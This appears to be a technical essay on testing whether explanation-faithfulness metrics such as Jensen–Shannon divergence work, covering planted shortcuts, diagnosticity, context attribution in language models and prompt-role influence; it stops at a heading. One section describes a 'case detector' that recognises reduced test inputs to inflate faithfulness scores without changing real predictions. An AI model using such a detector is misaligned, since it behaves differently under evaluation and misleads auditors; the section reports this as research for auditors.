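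Brinner and Zarrieß report state-of-the-art results on a task that requires selecting whole paragraphs, without training a specialised model. They chose padding because models learn to treat it as uninformative, but padding is unfamiliar input when a classifier actually processes it, and a blend of padding and a real word is probably more so. To limit the resulting artefacts, they add noise during the optimisation and randomly set some weights to 0 or 1. A tester could check the finished rationale by deleting its words outright and computing the JSD score, since the optimisation never removed words that way.

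## Testing whether a high score means a faithful rationale

A high JSD score means that removing the rationale changed the prediction. To test whether it also means the rationale is faithful, researchers need cases where they know, or have good reason to believe, what the classifier relied on. The clearest failure involves low scores and can be shown without an experiment, because a classifier can rely on a phrase whose removal barely changes the prediction.

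### Two phrases that each suffice

Suppose a film-review classifier has learned that either "superb" or "wonderful" is enough to make a review positive. It gives "A superb film with a wonderful cast" a probability of 0.97 of being positive. With invented numbers, deleting words has these effects:

| Deleted words | Probability of positive | JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| "wonderful" | 0.96 | 0.0005 |
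| "film" | 0.94 | 0.004 |
| "superb" and "wonderful" | 0.40 | 0.316 |

"Superb" and "wonderful" decide the class, but each scores close to zero on its own. "Film" ranks above both, perhaps only because removing it leaves odd English ("A superb with a wonderful cast"). Together, the two deciding words score about 130 times the sum of their separate scores. This breaks the independence part of the linearity assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg described, since the effect of removing "superb" depends on whether "wonderful" is still there.

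Softmax can produce a similar pattern even when the words contribute independently inside the network. Suppose each word adds 4 to the margin between the two logits, which would otherwise be −0.4. The probability of "positive" is then 0.9995 with both words, 0.973 with one and 0.40 with neither. Removing one word gives a JSD of 0.012 bits, and removing both gives 0.392. Here the change in the margin, 4 for each word and 8 for the pair, shows the independent contributions that JSD hides. It doesn't help in the first example, where the margin falls by only 0.53 and 0.30 for the single words but by 3.88 for the pair.

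Removing combinations of phrases exposes both kinds of redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten phrases have 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all, and a 300-word text has 44,850 pairs of words. Removing larger combinations also damages the text more, and a search over thousands of candidates will find some high scores by chance. A faster check is to run the classifier on each phrase alone, which takes one extra run per phrase. If "superb" by itself gives a probability of 0.95, but deleting it from the review changes nothing, something else in the review must support the same class. This check doesn't identify the other evidence.

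After scoring the combinations, a tester still has to divide the joint effect between the words. Applying Shapley values to the JSD scores in the table gives "superb" 0.159 bits and "wonderful" 0.157 bits, which match the words' roles much more closely.

But splitting a joint effect can also mislead. In a credit-scoring example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5. Correcting either interacting factor would remove the full 4. Shapley values split that 4 evenly, giving each factor 2, so an explanation limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. An applicant whose credit use had been misreported would then have no reason to check it.

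### Planting a shortcut

A more direct test is to build a classifier whose reasons are known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this by planting made-up words in training texts and letting those words determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** one made-up word indicates the positive class and another the negative class.
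- **Token in context:** these words determine the label only if a third made-up word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both words appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For each shortcut, they took a random text from the original dataset, inserted the words at random positions and set the label according to the rule. This made the training sets 20% larger. They used short film-review sentences, longer IMDb reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They trained both BERT and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network.

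Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the shortcuts. They were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts that all contained a shortcut. Classifiers trained only on the original data got 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts could have predicted the label.

Bastings and colleagues then measured what share of the planted words each scoring method ranked at the top. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

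| Scoring method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, from mask or unknown-word tokens | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

On BERT, summarising the gradient by its length found nearly every planted word, while summarising the same gradient by its mean missed most of them. Success on one kind of shortcut did not guarantee success on another. On the LSTM, gradient times input always found the single token, but its result fell to 0.35 for the token in context on IMDb. All these figures come from one training run per classifier.

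Bastings and colleagues used these texts to test scoring methods, but a tester could also use them to test a divergence score. The tester would delete the planted words and compute the JSD, then put them back, delete the same number of other words at random and compute it again. Over many texts and random draws, deleting the planted words should nearly always give the higher JSD.

The score also depends on the review into which the shortcut is inserted. The shortcut sets the label at random, so it agrees with the review about half the time. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 because of the planted word. Without that word, it relies on the rest of the review and gives "positive" a probability of, say, 0.93 for a favourable review and 0.07 for an unfavourable one. The JSD is 0.019 bits in the first case and 0.774 in the second, although the classifier followed the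 planted word both times. Low scores on the favourable reviews are another effect of redundancy, so the tester should report the two groups separately. Bastings and colleagues also tried a shortcut that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results for the scoring methods.

This set-up suits erasure tests unusually well because deleting a single planted word restores a genuine review, so the change in the prediction can't be caused by damaged text. For the two-word shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also scattered one of the words through ordinary training texts without changing their labels, so the classifier was also trained on texts with only one of the two words.

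The two-word shortcuts would also expose a weakness of JSD. Deleting either word disables the rule, so a rationale containing only one of them should score about as high as one containing both. The measure used by Bastings and colleagues would give the one-word rationale at most half the full score, because it counts how many of the planted words the explanation includes.

A planted word is also a much clearer signal than the evidence most classifiers rely on. A divergence score that failed the planted-word test would be hard to defend, but one that passed might still do badly when a prediction depends on many weak clues.

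*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses the opposite kind of control, examining classifiers that should not have associated any class with particular words or positions. A scoring method that still favours certain words or positions should do badly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The study measures both using the probability of the correct label, but a poorly performing classifier often predicts a different class. JSD would avoid that problem because it doesn't use the label.

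### Diagnosticity

Planted shortcuts require training a new classifier. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a test that works on existing ones. They define the diagnosticity of a metric F as the probability that it ranks two explanations of the same prediction correctly:

D(F) = P(F scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

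Nobody has a collection of explanation pairs whose true order is known, so they built an approximate one:

1. Pick a text and one of six scoring methods at random.
2. Use the method to give every token an importance score. This is u, the explanation presumed to be more faithful.
3. Give every token a random number between 0 and 1. This is v.
4. Record whether the metric scores u above v.

They generated 8,000 pairs for each dataset and classifier, using SST, IMDb and AG News with BERT and a convolutional network (CNN). These are the averages over the three datasets:

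| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with output | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of tokens removed before a decision flip | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Decision flip after removing the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

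Monotonicity checks whether the predicted class's probability rises as more important tokens are added back to the text. The correlation metric compares each token's importance with the model's output when only that token is missing.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are both diagnostic and need little computation. It is less clear which of the two to choose, because comprehensiveness led by 3 points on BERT but by only 0.4 points on the CNN, which could easily be chance. Even the best metric did not rank the real explanation first in almost a quarter of cases.

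Ties must account for most of the failures that leave decision flips at 8.1%, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Removing one token rarely changes the decision, so both explanations usually score zero, and the procedure counts a tie as a failure.

Chan and colleagues did not test JSD. It takes continuous values, so ties should rarely lower its result. On SST and IMDb, which have two classes, JSD should mostly behave like comprehensiveness. It might do slightly worse, because removing random tokens sometimes raises the predicted class's probability. This lowers the random explanation's comprehensiveness score but raises its JSD score, because JSD has no sign.

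#### What the test presupposes

The main objection is that the procedure is circular. It treats the output of a scoring method, u, as more faithful than random numbers, but the metrics are supposed to establish whether such methods are faithful. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox and respond by requiring only that u is very likely to be more faithful. They prove that if this probability is above 1 − ε for every pair, the estimated diagnosticity is off by less than ε.

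That proof helps only if ε is small, and they don't measure it. They argue that it should be small because scoring methods, unlike random numbers, use information from the classifier. The shortcut experiments give some reason to doubt this. Two of the six scoring methods average the components of a gradient or an integrated gradient, and on BERT the mean gradient put fewer than half of the planted words at the top. It may still beat random numbers on average, but that is much weaker than beating them on nearly every text. In the worst case, an ε of only 0.02 could reverse the 3-point gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

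The pool of methods may also favour metrics that remove tokens, because two of the methods, word omission and LIME, work by removing words.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replace the random explanations with ones that are unfaithful for a known reason. They edit the facts stored in a language model so that one copy gives Berlin as the capital of France and another gives London. Both copies answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first. Across four tasks and two models, all seven metrics they tested often failed to beat a random baseline. Metrics with continuous scores did better than those with yes-or-no results.

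Those metrics evaluate explanations written in sentences, so the results don't carry over directly to JSD, but the design could. A researcher could train two classifiers on different planted shortcuts and give them texts in which both shortcuts appear and point to the same class. The predictions would match, but each rationale would be faithful to only one classifier. A good score should be higher when it is computed with the classifier that uses the rationale.

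### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that a developer can raise a classifier's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary texts. This works because a text with its rationale removed looks different from a complete one.

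Their method adds a second BERT model, the case detector, in front of the classifier. It learns to recognise whether an input is a complete text, a rationale alone, or a text without its rationale. For the two kinds of reduced input, it also identifies the class that the classifier originally predicted. What happens next depends on the case:

- For a complete text, the original classifier makes the prediction as usual.
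- For a rationale alone, the system gives the original class a probability of 1.
- For a text without its rationale, the system gives the original class a probability of 0 and another class, chosen at random, a probability of 1.

They tested this on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, with the top 10% of tokens as the rationale. Comprehensiveness rose sharply for every scoring method:

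| Scoring method | Film reviews, before → after | BoolQ, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.03 → 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.73 |
| Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.01 → 0.65 |

F1, the accuracy measure, stayed at 92.4 for film reviews and 58.4 for BoolQ. Sufficiency improved less, by an average of 0.05 and 0.20 respectively, partly because the film-review classifier was already 85.8% confident when given only the rationale. The paper reports identical results for random explanations on both datasets, which may be a copying error.

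#### Would JSD rise too?

Hsia and colleagues list JSD among similar metrics but do not test it, so what follows is a derivation. Suppose the detector works perfectly and the system moves all the probability to class k, which had probability r in the full prediction. The JSD formula then simplifies to:

JSD = 1 − ½ [(1 + r) log₂(1 + r) − r log₂ r]

The altered system's score depends only on r and approaches 1 bit as r approaches 0. In one illustration, a review has a 0.70 probability of being positive, which falls to 0.40 without the rationale. The unaltered system's JSD is 0.067 bits. The altered system returns 0 instead of 0.40, which raises comprehensiveness from 0.30 to 0.70 and JSD to 0.493 bits, the highest possible for this full prediction. For the Geneva article, JSD would rise from 0.241 bits to between 0.855 and 0.929, depending on which class the altered system chose.

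JSD therefore doesn't protect against this manipulation. With three or more classes, a system could also manipulate JSD without affecting comprehensiveness, by leaving the predicted class's probability unchanged and swapping the probabilities of the others.

It is hard to defend the altered system's high scores as correct descriptions of a different classifier, even though its output does collapse when the rationale is missing. Random explanations of the altered film-review system scored 0.65, well above the 0.38 for LIME on the original, and few people would accept that random words explain a prediction better than LIME does. The two systems also give the same predictions on complete texts, so the difference in scores comes entirely from inputs that users would never submit.

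A case detector has to be added deliberately, so this manipulation is mainly a concern for auditors who receive a classifier from a company with an interest in the result. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each classifier and scoring method, so a detector would probably be less reliable if the auditor chose the scoring method, rationale length and removal method after receiving the classifier.

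### The influence of the remaining words

A classifier's response to a reduced text also depends on what is left in it. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, examined this for sufficiency, which is measured by giving the classifier only the rationale. They used human-marked rationales from six datasets and four small models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo).

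If a low sufficiency value means that a rationale is informative, a model should benefit from learning to attend to it. Researchers tested this by training versions of each model with an extra penalty when its attention differed from the human rationale. They also trained models to identify which tokens belonged to the rationale. Sufficiency had no clear relationship with how much attention training helped or how well models identified rationale tokens. Across datasets, its correlation with the benefit of attention training was −0.49 for BERT, in the expected direction but far from statistically significant.

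For individual texts, they compared the 10% with the highest sufficiency values, whose rationales should be the least informative, with the 10% with the lowest. Contrary to their expectations, the models usually classified the high-value texts more accurately. After attention training, the accuracy gap for BERT was 62 percentage points on the task where the training had helped most and 15 on the task where it had helped least. The gaps were 75 and 38 points for GPT-Neo, but only 1 and −7 for ModernBERT.

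Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency reflects the influence of the words outside the rationale, and they suggest calling it "contextual impact". The accuracy gap is weaker support for this than it appears, because it partly follows from how sufficiency is calculated. They use the probability of the correct label. If that probability is 0.95 for the full text, sufficiency can be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.95, but if it is 0.10, sufficiency can't exceed 0.10. Sufficiency can therefore be very high only when the model gives the correct label a high probability on the full text.

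Their broader point still holds, and they suggest that it may be a reason to reconsider comprehensiveness too. It also applies to a JSD score, since the reduced prediction q is the classifier's prediction from the context alone. Suppose "superb" adds 3 to the margin in favour of "positive" in two reviews. The rest of the first review favours "positive" by 3, and the rest of the second favours "negative" by 1.5. Removing "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.998 to 0.953 in the first review and from 0.82 to 0.18 in the second. The JSD scores are 0.018 and 0.315 bits respectively. The word adds the same amount to the margin in both reviews, but its score is about 17 times as high in the second, where the context favours the opposite label.

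Comparing several rationales for one text does not remove this effect, because each rationale leaves a different context behind. A tester can at least report the model's prediction for the context alongside the score. A low score with a confident prediction suggests that the context supports the same class, so the rationale may still have mattered.

### When metrics disagree

Faithfulness metrics often disagree more than they would if they all measured the same quantity with some error. Chan and colleagues compared four explanations of a CNN's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Word omission ranked first and LIME last by sufficiency, but the two swapped places when ranked by the share of tokens removed before the decision flipped.

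More recent work finds the same problem with explanations written in sentences. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two yes-or-no faithfulness metrics to explanations from four language models. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the metrics gave different results for 48% of explanations on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% for Mistral 7B to 54% for Llama 70B.

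Shanklin and colleagues prove that such disagreement can occur even without measurement error. They construct a model with four features and compare three explanations on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which measures how badly the importance scores predict the change when a feature is removed. Each explanation's two highest-scoring features form its rationale. If the model's output is read as the probability of the predicted class in a two-class task, starting from 1, it is also possible to add JSD:

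| Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | JSD in bits (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.493 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.549 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each give the best score to a different explanation, and JSD gives its best score to the same one as comprehensiveness. Redundancy explains much of the conflict. Removing only feature 3 lowers the probability by 0.10 and removing only feature 4 lowers it by 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.95. Infidelity, as used here, tests one feature at a time, so it doesn't measure this joint effect. In this example, adding a feature never lowers the output, so no feature can count against the prediction.

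Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement: researchers may have different concepts of faithfulness, define the same concept in different ways, or measure the same precisely defined quantity with different errors. They argue that the second possibility best describes the metrics they studied. If they are right, better measurement will not make the metrics converge, and averaging them would combine different quantities. Some choices are harder to classify. For example, deleting a word and masking it could be two attempts to measure the same dependence, or they could define two different kinds.

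### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg defend imperfect metrics. They observe that researchers often treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and then use a counterexample to show that a method lacks it. They consider this unproductive because any explanation simplifies the process it describes and loses some information, so it will always diverge from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" because every method fails by that standard.

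They propose asking instead whether a method is faithful enough to be useful, and suggest two ways of grading its faithfulness. The first is by model and task, since a method might work for film reviews but not for question answering. The second is by region of the input space, so that a user could trust explanations for some kinds of text, or even for a single text, without trusting the method everywhere. They leave it to other researchers to define these grades formally.

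On this view, a metric can be useful for ranking scoring methods without being right about every rationale. Suppose it gives the better of two explanations a higher score for 75% of texts, and its mistakes are independent. Over 100 texts, it would score the better method higher on about 75, give or take four or five, so the overall ranking would almost certainly be correct.

The weak point of this defence is its assumption that errors are independent across texts. Redundancy, damaged text and the influence of context can all bias scores in the same direction across many texts. Suppose one method consistently selects a single compact phrase from reviews that repeat their verdict, while another selects scattered words whose removal makes sentences unreadable. A larger sample will then make the wrong ranking look more certain. The defence is strongest when the methods produce rationales of similar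 length and form, and when the ranking stays the same under a different removal method.

JSD also doesn't provide a scale for grading faithfulness. A score of 0.50 bits, for example, doesn't mean that a rationale is half faithful. To help calibrate the score, a researcher could train separate classifiers on texts with a planted shortcut that predicts the label 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, measure how often each classifier follows the shortcut on held-out texts, and check whether the average JSD score for the planted words rises with that rate.

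## Applying the score to language models that generate text

A classifier returns one probability per class, while a language model that generates text returns one for every token in its vocabulary (about 152,000 for Qwen2-7B) each time it generates a token. The JSD formula stays the same, but a tester has to decide which of these probabilities to compare and at which points in the answer.

### Reading a prediction from label words

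In the simplest case, a prompt lists World, Sports, Business and Science and asks for the topic of the Rangers headline. The tester records the probability of each label word as the next token. Suppose these are 0.027, 0.72, 0.135 and 0.018. They add up to 0.90, and dividing each by 0.90 gives the same full prediction as before, p = (0.03, 0.80, 0.15, 0.02). The other 0.10 is the probability of everything else the model might write next, such as "The" or "Unclear".

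Renormalising in this way throws away the remaining probability, which may change when the tester removes a rationale. Here are three invented cases:

| What the model does | Total probability of label words, before → after | JSD after renormalising (bits) | JSD with "anything else" as a fifth class (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops giving a label | 0.90 → 0.10 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Never starts with a label | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.199 | 0.002 |
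| Gives a label both times | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.199 | 0.189 |

In the first case, the removal leaves the model unsure, so it mostly starts a reply like "I can't tell". The label words keep their relative probabilities, so the renormalised score is 0 even though the model's behaviour changes drastically. In the second case, the model was nearly certain to start with "The topic is", which left 1% for the label words. Removing "Dan Moore" rearranges that 1% just as it rearranged the classifier's whole distribution earlier, and renormalising makes the shift look a hundred times larger than it is. The third prompt works as intended, so the two scores nearly agree.

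The five-class score splits exactly into two parts. If the label words have a total probability of a before the removal and b after it:

five-class JSD = JSD((a, 1 − a), (b, 1 − b)) + ½(a + b) · J

The first part measures how much probability moves into or out of the label words, and J measures how much moves among them. J is the renormalised JSD with the two predictions weighted in proportion to a and b instead of equally. Reporting a and b next to a renormalised score lets readers see what that score leaves out. If a is small for the full text, the tester should rewrite the prompt until the model answers with a label.

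A label can take several forms. "Sports", "sports" and "Sports" with a space in front are usually different tokens, so the tester should add up their probabilities. If a label takes more than one token, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it.

### Scoring a whole answer

Many language models answer questions from retrieved documents, and users want to know which sentence an answer came from. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, propose a method called ARC-JSD, which treats each sentence of the retrieved text as a candidate rationale:

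1. Let the model answer the question with the full context, and keep that answer.
2. Remove one sentence from the context.
3. Feed the same answer back in, and record the next-token distribution at every position of the answer.
4. Compute the JSD from the full-context distribution at each position, and add up the results.
5. Put the sentence back, and repeat for every other sentence.

With pⱼ for the distribution at position j of the answer given the full context, and qᵢⱼ for the one without sentence i:

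score of sentence i = Σⱼ JSD(pⱼ, qᵢⱼ)

The method attributes the answer to the sentence with the highest total. Holding the answer fixed keeps the positions aligned. If the model wrote a new answer each time, "A mosquito has two wings" and "Mosquitoes have two wings" would differ from the first token. Fixing the answer also saves time, because a model can process an existing answer in one run instead of generating it token by token.

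The separate terms of the sum show which part of the answer depended on the sentence. In the mosquito example, the token "two" had the highest JSD. In an answer about who founded a Scottish shipyard, the tokens with the highest JSD were "Am", "Wil", "Ay" and "re", which are fragments of the founders' names, Amos and Wilfrid Ayre.

Holding the answer fixed can also hide its dependence on the source. After "Wil", a model may well predict "frid" without the source. If a long answer gives the founding date twice, the model can copy the second mention from the first, so removing the source sentence will mainly affect the first.

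#### Cost and accuracy

ARC-JSD needs one run per sentence plus one for the full context, and no gradients or extra training. Li and colleagues tested it on three question-answering datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | Average sentences of context | Runs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA (English part) | 440 | 4.8 | About 6 |
| HotpotQA | 1,000 | 51.1 | About 52 |
| MuSiQue | 1,000 | 93.6 | About 95 |

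The Jensen–Shannon score has been compared with three other methods. ALTI-Logit adds up each layer's contribution to the output, and MIRAGE uses gradients. ContextCite runs the model 32 or 256 times with different combinations of sentences removed, then fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities of the answer.

The paper's formulas overstate how much more compute ContextCite needs than ARC-JSD. A run takes about 2PT operations per sentence, where P is the number of model parameters and T is the number of tokens per sentence. For a context of |C| sentences, ARC-JSD makes about |C| runs, which take about 2PT|C|² operations in total. For ContextCite with 256 runs, the paper lists 2PT × 256², as if the context also had 256 sentences, but the correct figure is at most 2PT × 256 × |C|. On MuSiQue, ContextCite therefore needs at most 2.7 times as much compute as ARC-JSD, not 7.5 times, which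 is consistent with the speedup of up to three times that Li and colleagues claim. With 32 runs, ContextCite needs only about a third of the compute of ARC-JSD on MuSiQue, but Li and colleagues found it less accurate.

Accuracy was how often the top-scoring sentence was one that the dataset marks as evidence. On Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, ARC-JSD beat all the alternatives by an average of about 10.7%. It also had the best balance of compute and accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B and the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next.

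Checking whether a method ranks the marked sentence first is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness. If a model named the shipyard's founder from what it learned in training and ignored the context, a faithful method should give every sentence a low score, but the evaluation would still favor a method that ranked the marked sentence first.

Counting only the top sentence is also lenient on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. For example, it would give ARC-JSD full marks on both of the following questions. One asks where the parent company of the grocery chain Tom Thumb is headquartered. The passage that gives the company's location scored 6.73 and the one that connects it to Tom Thumb scored 6.14, so ARC-JSD found both steps. The other asks for the birth date of a member of the pop group Ratata. The sentence with the singer's birth date scored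 18.64, but the one that names him as the group's frontman scored only 0.11. Other sentences in the context also connect him with the group, which may explain the low score.

Some of the published scores are too high for the formula to produce. For the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre.", the top sentence scored 41.86. Each token can add at most 1 bit, so that score would require at least 42 tokens, but the answer has only four words. If the code multiplied every score by the same factor, the ranking would still be correct, but the values would not be in bits.

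The scale matters because Li and colleagues also suggest an absolute threshold. If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, which they describe as roughly the median noise, the system should report that the answer used no evidence from the context. The threshold is sensible because without it the method always identifies some sentence as evidence. However, two sentences that state the same fact could both score below the threshold because each makes the other redundant, even though the answer relied on them.

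#### An example that favours the other side

Li and colleagues argue that TVD is too coarse for this task because it doesn't reflect which tokens gain or lose probability. In their example, three tokens start with probabilities of 0.52, 0.43 and 0.05. One change moves 0.05 from the least likely token to the middle one, which leaves the top token the same. Another moves 0.05 from the top token to the middle one, which then becomes the most likely. TVD is 0.05 in both cases, although only the latter change alters what the model would write.

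They do not give the JSD scores for this example, which are 0.026 bits for the harmless change and 0.0019 bits for the one that alters the output. JSD therefore ranks the two in the wrong order, scoring the harmless change about 14 times higher. This happens because JSD is sensitive to proportional changes, as described earlier, and the harmless change removes all of the least likely token's probability.

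In the paper's experiments, JSD still balanced accuracy and computation better than TVD, KL and two other measures. That result is better evidence for JSD than the example is.

### Synonyms and answer length

A classifier's classes usually mean different things, but many of a language model's tokens mean nearly the same thing. If the next word is "large" with a probability of 0.60 and "big" with 0.30, and removing a sentence swaps these probabilities, the JSD is 0.074 bits, although the meaning has hardly changed. Suppose removing another sentence lowers the probability of the correct answer, "two", from 0.95 to 0.85 and raises that of a false answer, "four", from 0.05 to 0.15. The false answer is now three times as likely, but the JSD is only 0.021 bits.

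Adding up the probabilities of synonyms before computing the score would reduce the first result to 0. Merging classes never raises JSD, so grouping cannot create new shifts. But someone has to decide which tokens to group, and the right choice depends on the sentence. For example, "big" and "large" are interchangeable when describing a harbour, but "big brother" usually means an older brother.

A sum over tokens also grows with the length of the answer. If removing an irrelevant sentence shifts every token by 0.002 bits, the total is 0.02 bits for a ten-token answer and 0.40 bits for a 200-token answer. The ten-token answer would reach the threshold of 0.02 bits from noise alone, and the 200-token answer would score higher than a short answer in which a single decisive token had shifted by 0.30 bits.

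JSD summed over tokens tends to grow with answer length. This does not affect the ranking of sentences for one answer, since every total covers the same tokens, but it does affect comparisons between answers, thresholds and dataset averages. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this growth but dilutes short, important passages. If one token has a JSD of 0.50 bits and the rest have zero, the average is 0.10 bits in a five-token answer and 0.01 bits in a fifty-token answer. Reporting the highest single-token score next to the average makes such cases visible.

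Ghasemi Madani and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the length. To test explanations of biographies written by language models, they have each model write ten tokens, then they score each token and average the scores. They report the logarithm of the ratio between this average and the score of a random explanation, so 0 means no better than random. The ratio makes different models easier to compare, but it doesn't show the size of the effect. A score of 0.002 against a random 0.001 gives the same result as 0.2 against 0.1.

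The summed JSD also differs from the JSD between the two distributions over whole answers, which cannot exceed 1 bit. But if the answers are sampled from the model with the full context, the average sum of KL(pⱼ‖qⱼ) equals the KL divergence between those two distributions. This is an argument for KL that does not arise with a single prediction. However, one token with a tiny probability in the reduced context can dominate the sum.

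### The influence of each part of a prompt

IHDec, described earlier, measures a role's influence by the JSD that results from deleting that role's text, and repeats the measurement at every token as the model writes. The developer's system prompt should outrank the user's messages, which should outrank the assistant's earlier replies. To compare how well models respect this ranking, Liu and colleagues used only the first token of the reply, so the score cannot exceed 1 bit and does not depend on the reply's length.

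One test compared Llama 3.1 8B with ISE, a version of it trained to treat the roles in a conversation differently, on a benchmark of formatting rules. The system prompt had clearly more influence on ISE in conversations where ISE obeyed it than in those where it did not. The original model showed no such difference. When ISE obeyed the rules in a single exchange, the system prompt mostly had more influence than the user. In longer conversations, the system prompt did not have more influence than the user on average, even when ISE obeyed. When the instructions conflicted, the user often had more influence.

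A score computed on the first token suits some rules better than others. A rule to write in capital letters affects the first token. But one example system prompt in the paper requires every reply to end with "Is there anything else I can help with?". The model can follow or break that rule with the same first token, so a low score would not show that the model was ignoring the system prompt.

#### The position control

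The user's message normally comes last, so its influence might be due to its position instead of its role. Liu and colleagues checked this by moving the system prompt to just before the reply and repeating the measurement on the original Llama model. If only position mattered, the system prompt would now have had the most influence. In the conversations where the model broke the rules, the lower-ranking roles still had disproportionate influence, and the gap grew in longer conversations and when instructions conflicted.

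The paper concludes that the score tracks the role and not its position. The result shows that being last is not enough to make the system prompt dominate, but position may still have an effect. A system prompt at the end is also an unusual format for a model that normally receives it first. In a long conversation, removing "the user" removes several messages, which may contain much more text than the system prompt. Removing an equal number of tokens from each role would test whether length explains part of the gap.

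Liu and colleagues describe their finding as an association because a large JSD does not by itself prove direct causal influence. Removing the instruction caused the change in the output, since nothing else differed between the two runs. But the change could have come from losing the instruction's content or from side effects such as a shorter prompt and a different spread of attention. Replacing the instruction with an irrelevant one of the same length would help separate these explanations.

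### Hellinger distance in ReAGent

In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) computed Hellinger distance over the whole vocabulary for the same kind of comparison when they evaluated ReAGent and seven other methods with soft erasure. ReAGent itself is a feature scoring method that replaces parts of a prompt with words proposed by another model. It updates its scores based on how much the probability falls for the token that the model being explained would have written.

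They had first tried to evaluate explanations by the fall in that token's probability too. With so many possible tokens, its probability was very sensitive and often dropped almost to zero whichever parts of the prompt they perturbed. If a token's probability starts at 0.30 and falls to nearly 0 every time, every explanation scores about 0.30, whether it is good or bad.

Zhao and Shan say they chose Hellinger distance because it is simple, symmetric, and bounded between 0 and 1. JSD in bits shares the last two properties, so their choice is not evidence against it.

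For longer outputs, they score every fifth token and average the results, which saves computing time. This is reasonable for a long biography, where the evidence affects many tokens, but in a short factual answer it could easily skip the one token that matters, such as "two" in the mosquito answer. The models they tested are old and have at most 6.7 billion parameters, but the problem with single-token probabilities comes from vocabulary size, which has not shrunk since.

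### Comparing final answers instead of tokens

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and a tester may want to know which sentence of it mattered. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, delete nothing from the text. They return to the point just before a sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and record the final answers. They do the same from the point just after the sentence. The importance of the sentence is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers:

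importance = KL(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

When the model continues freely, it often replaces a sentence with one that is much the same, which would make an important sentence look unimportant. The method therefore counts only continuations whose replacement sentence has a different meaning, according to a numerical measure of similarity.

Comparing the final answers of sampled continuations avoids several problems with token probabilities. Two continuations with different wording but the same answer count as the same outcome, the length of the text does not inflate the score, and the model writes every continuation itself. The method also works without access to probabilities. Its main drawback is computing time. The chains of thought averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence would require about 14,400 continuations for a single chain.

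Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model's solutions to ten mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer more than sentences in which it calculated. In one problem, the model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed a different approach in its thirteenth sentence, which led to the correct answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer at that point would not have revealed the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

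#### KL with sampled answers

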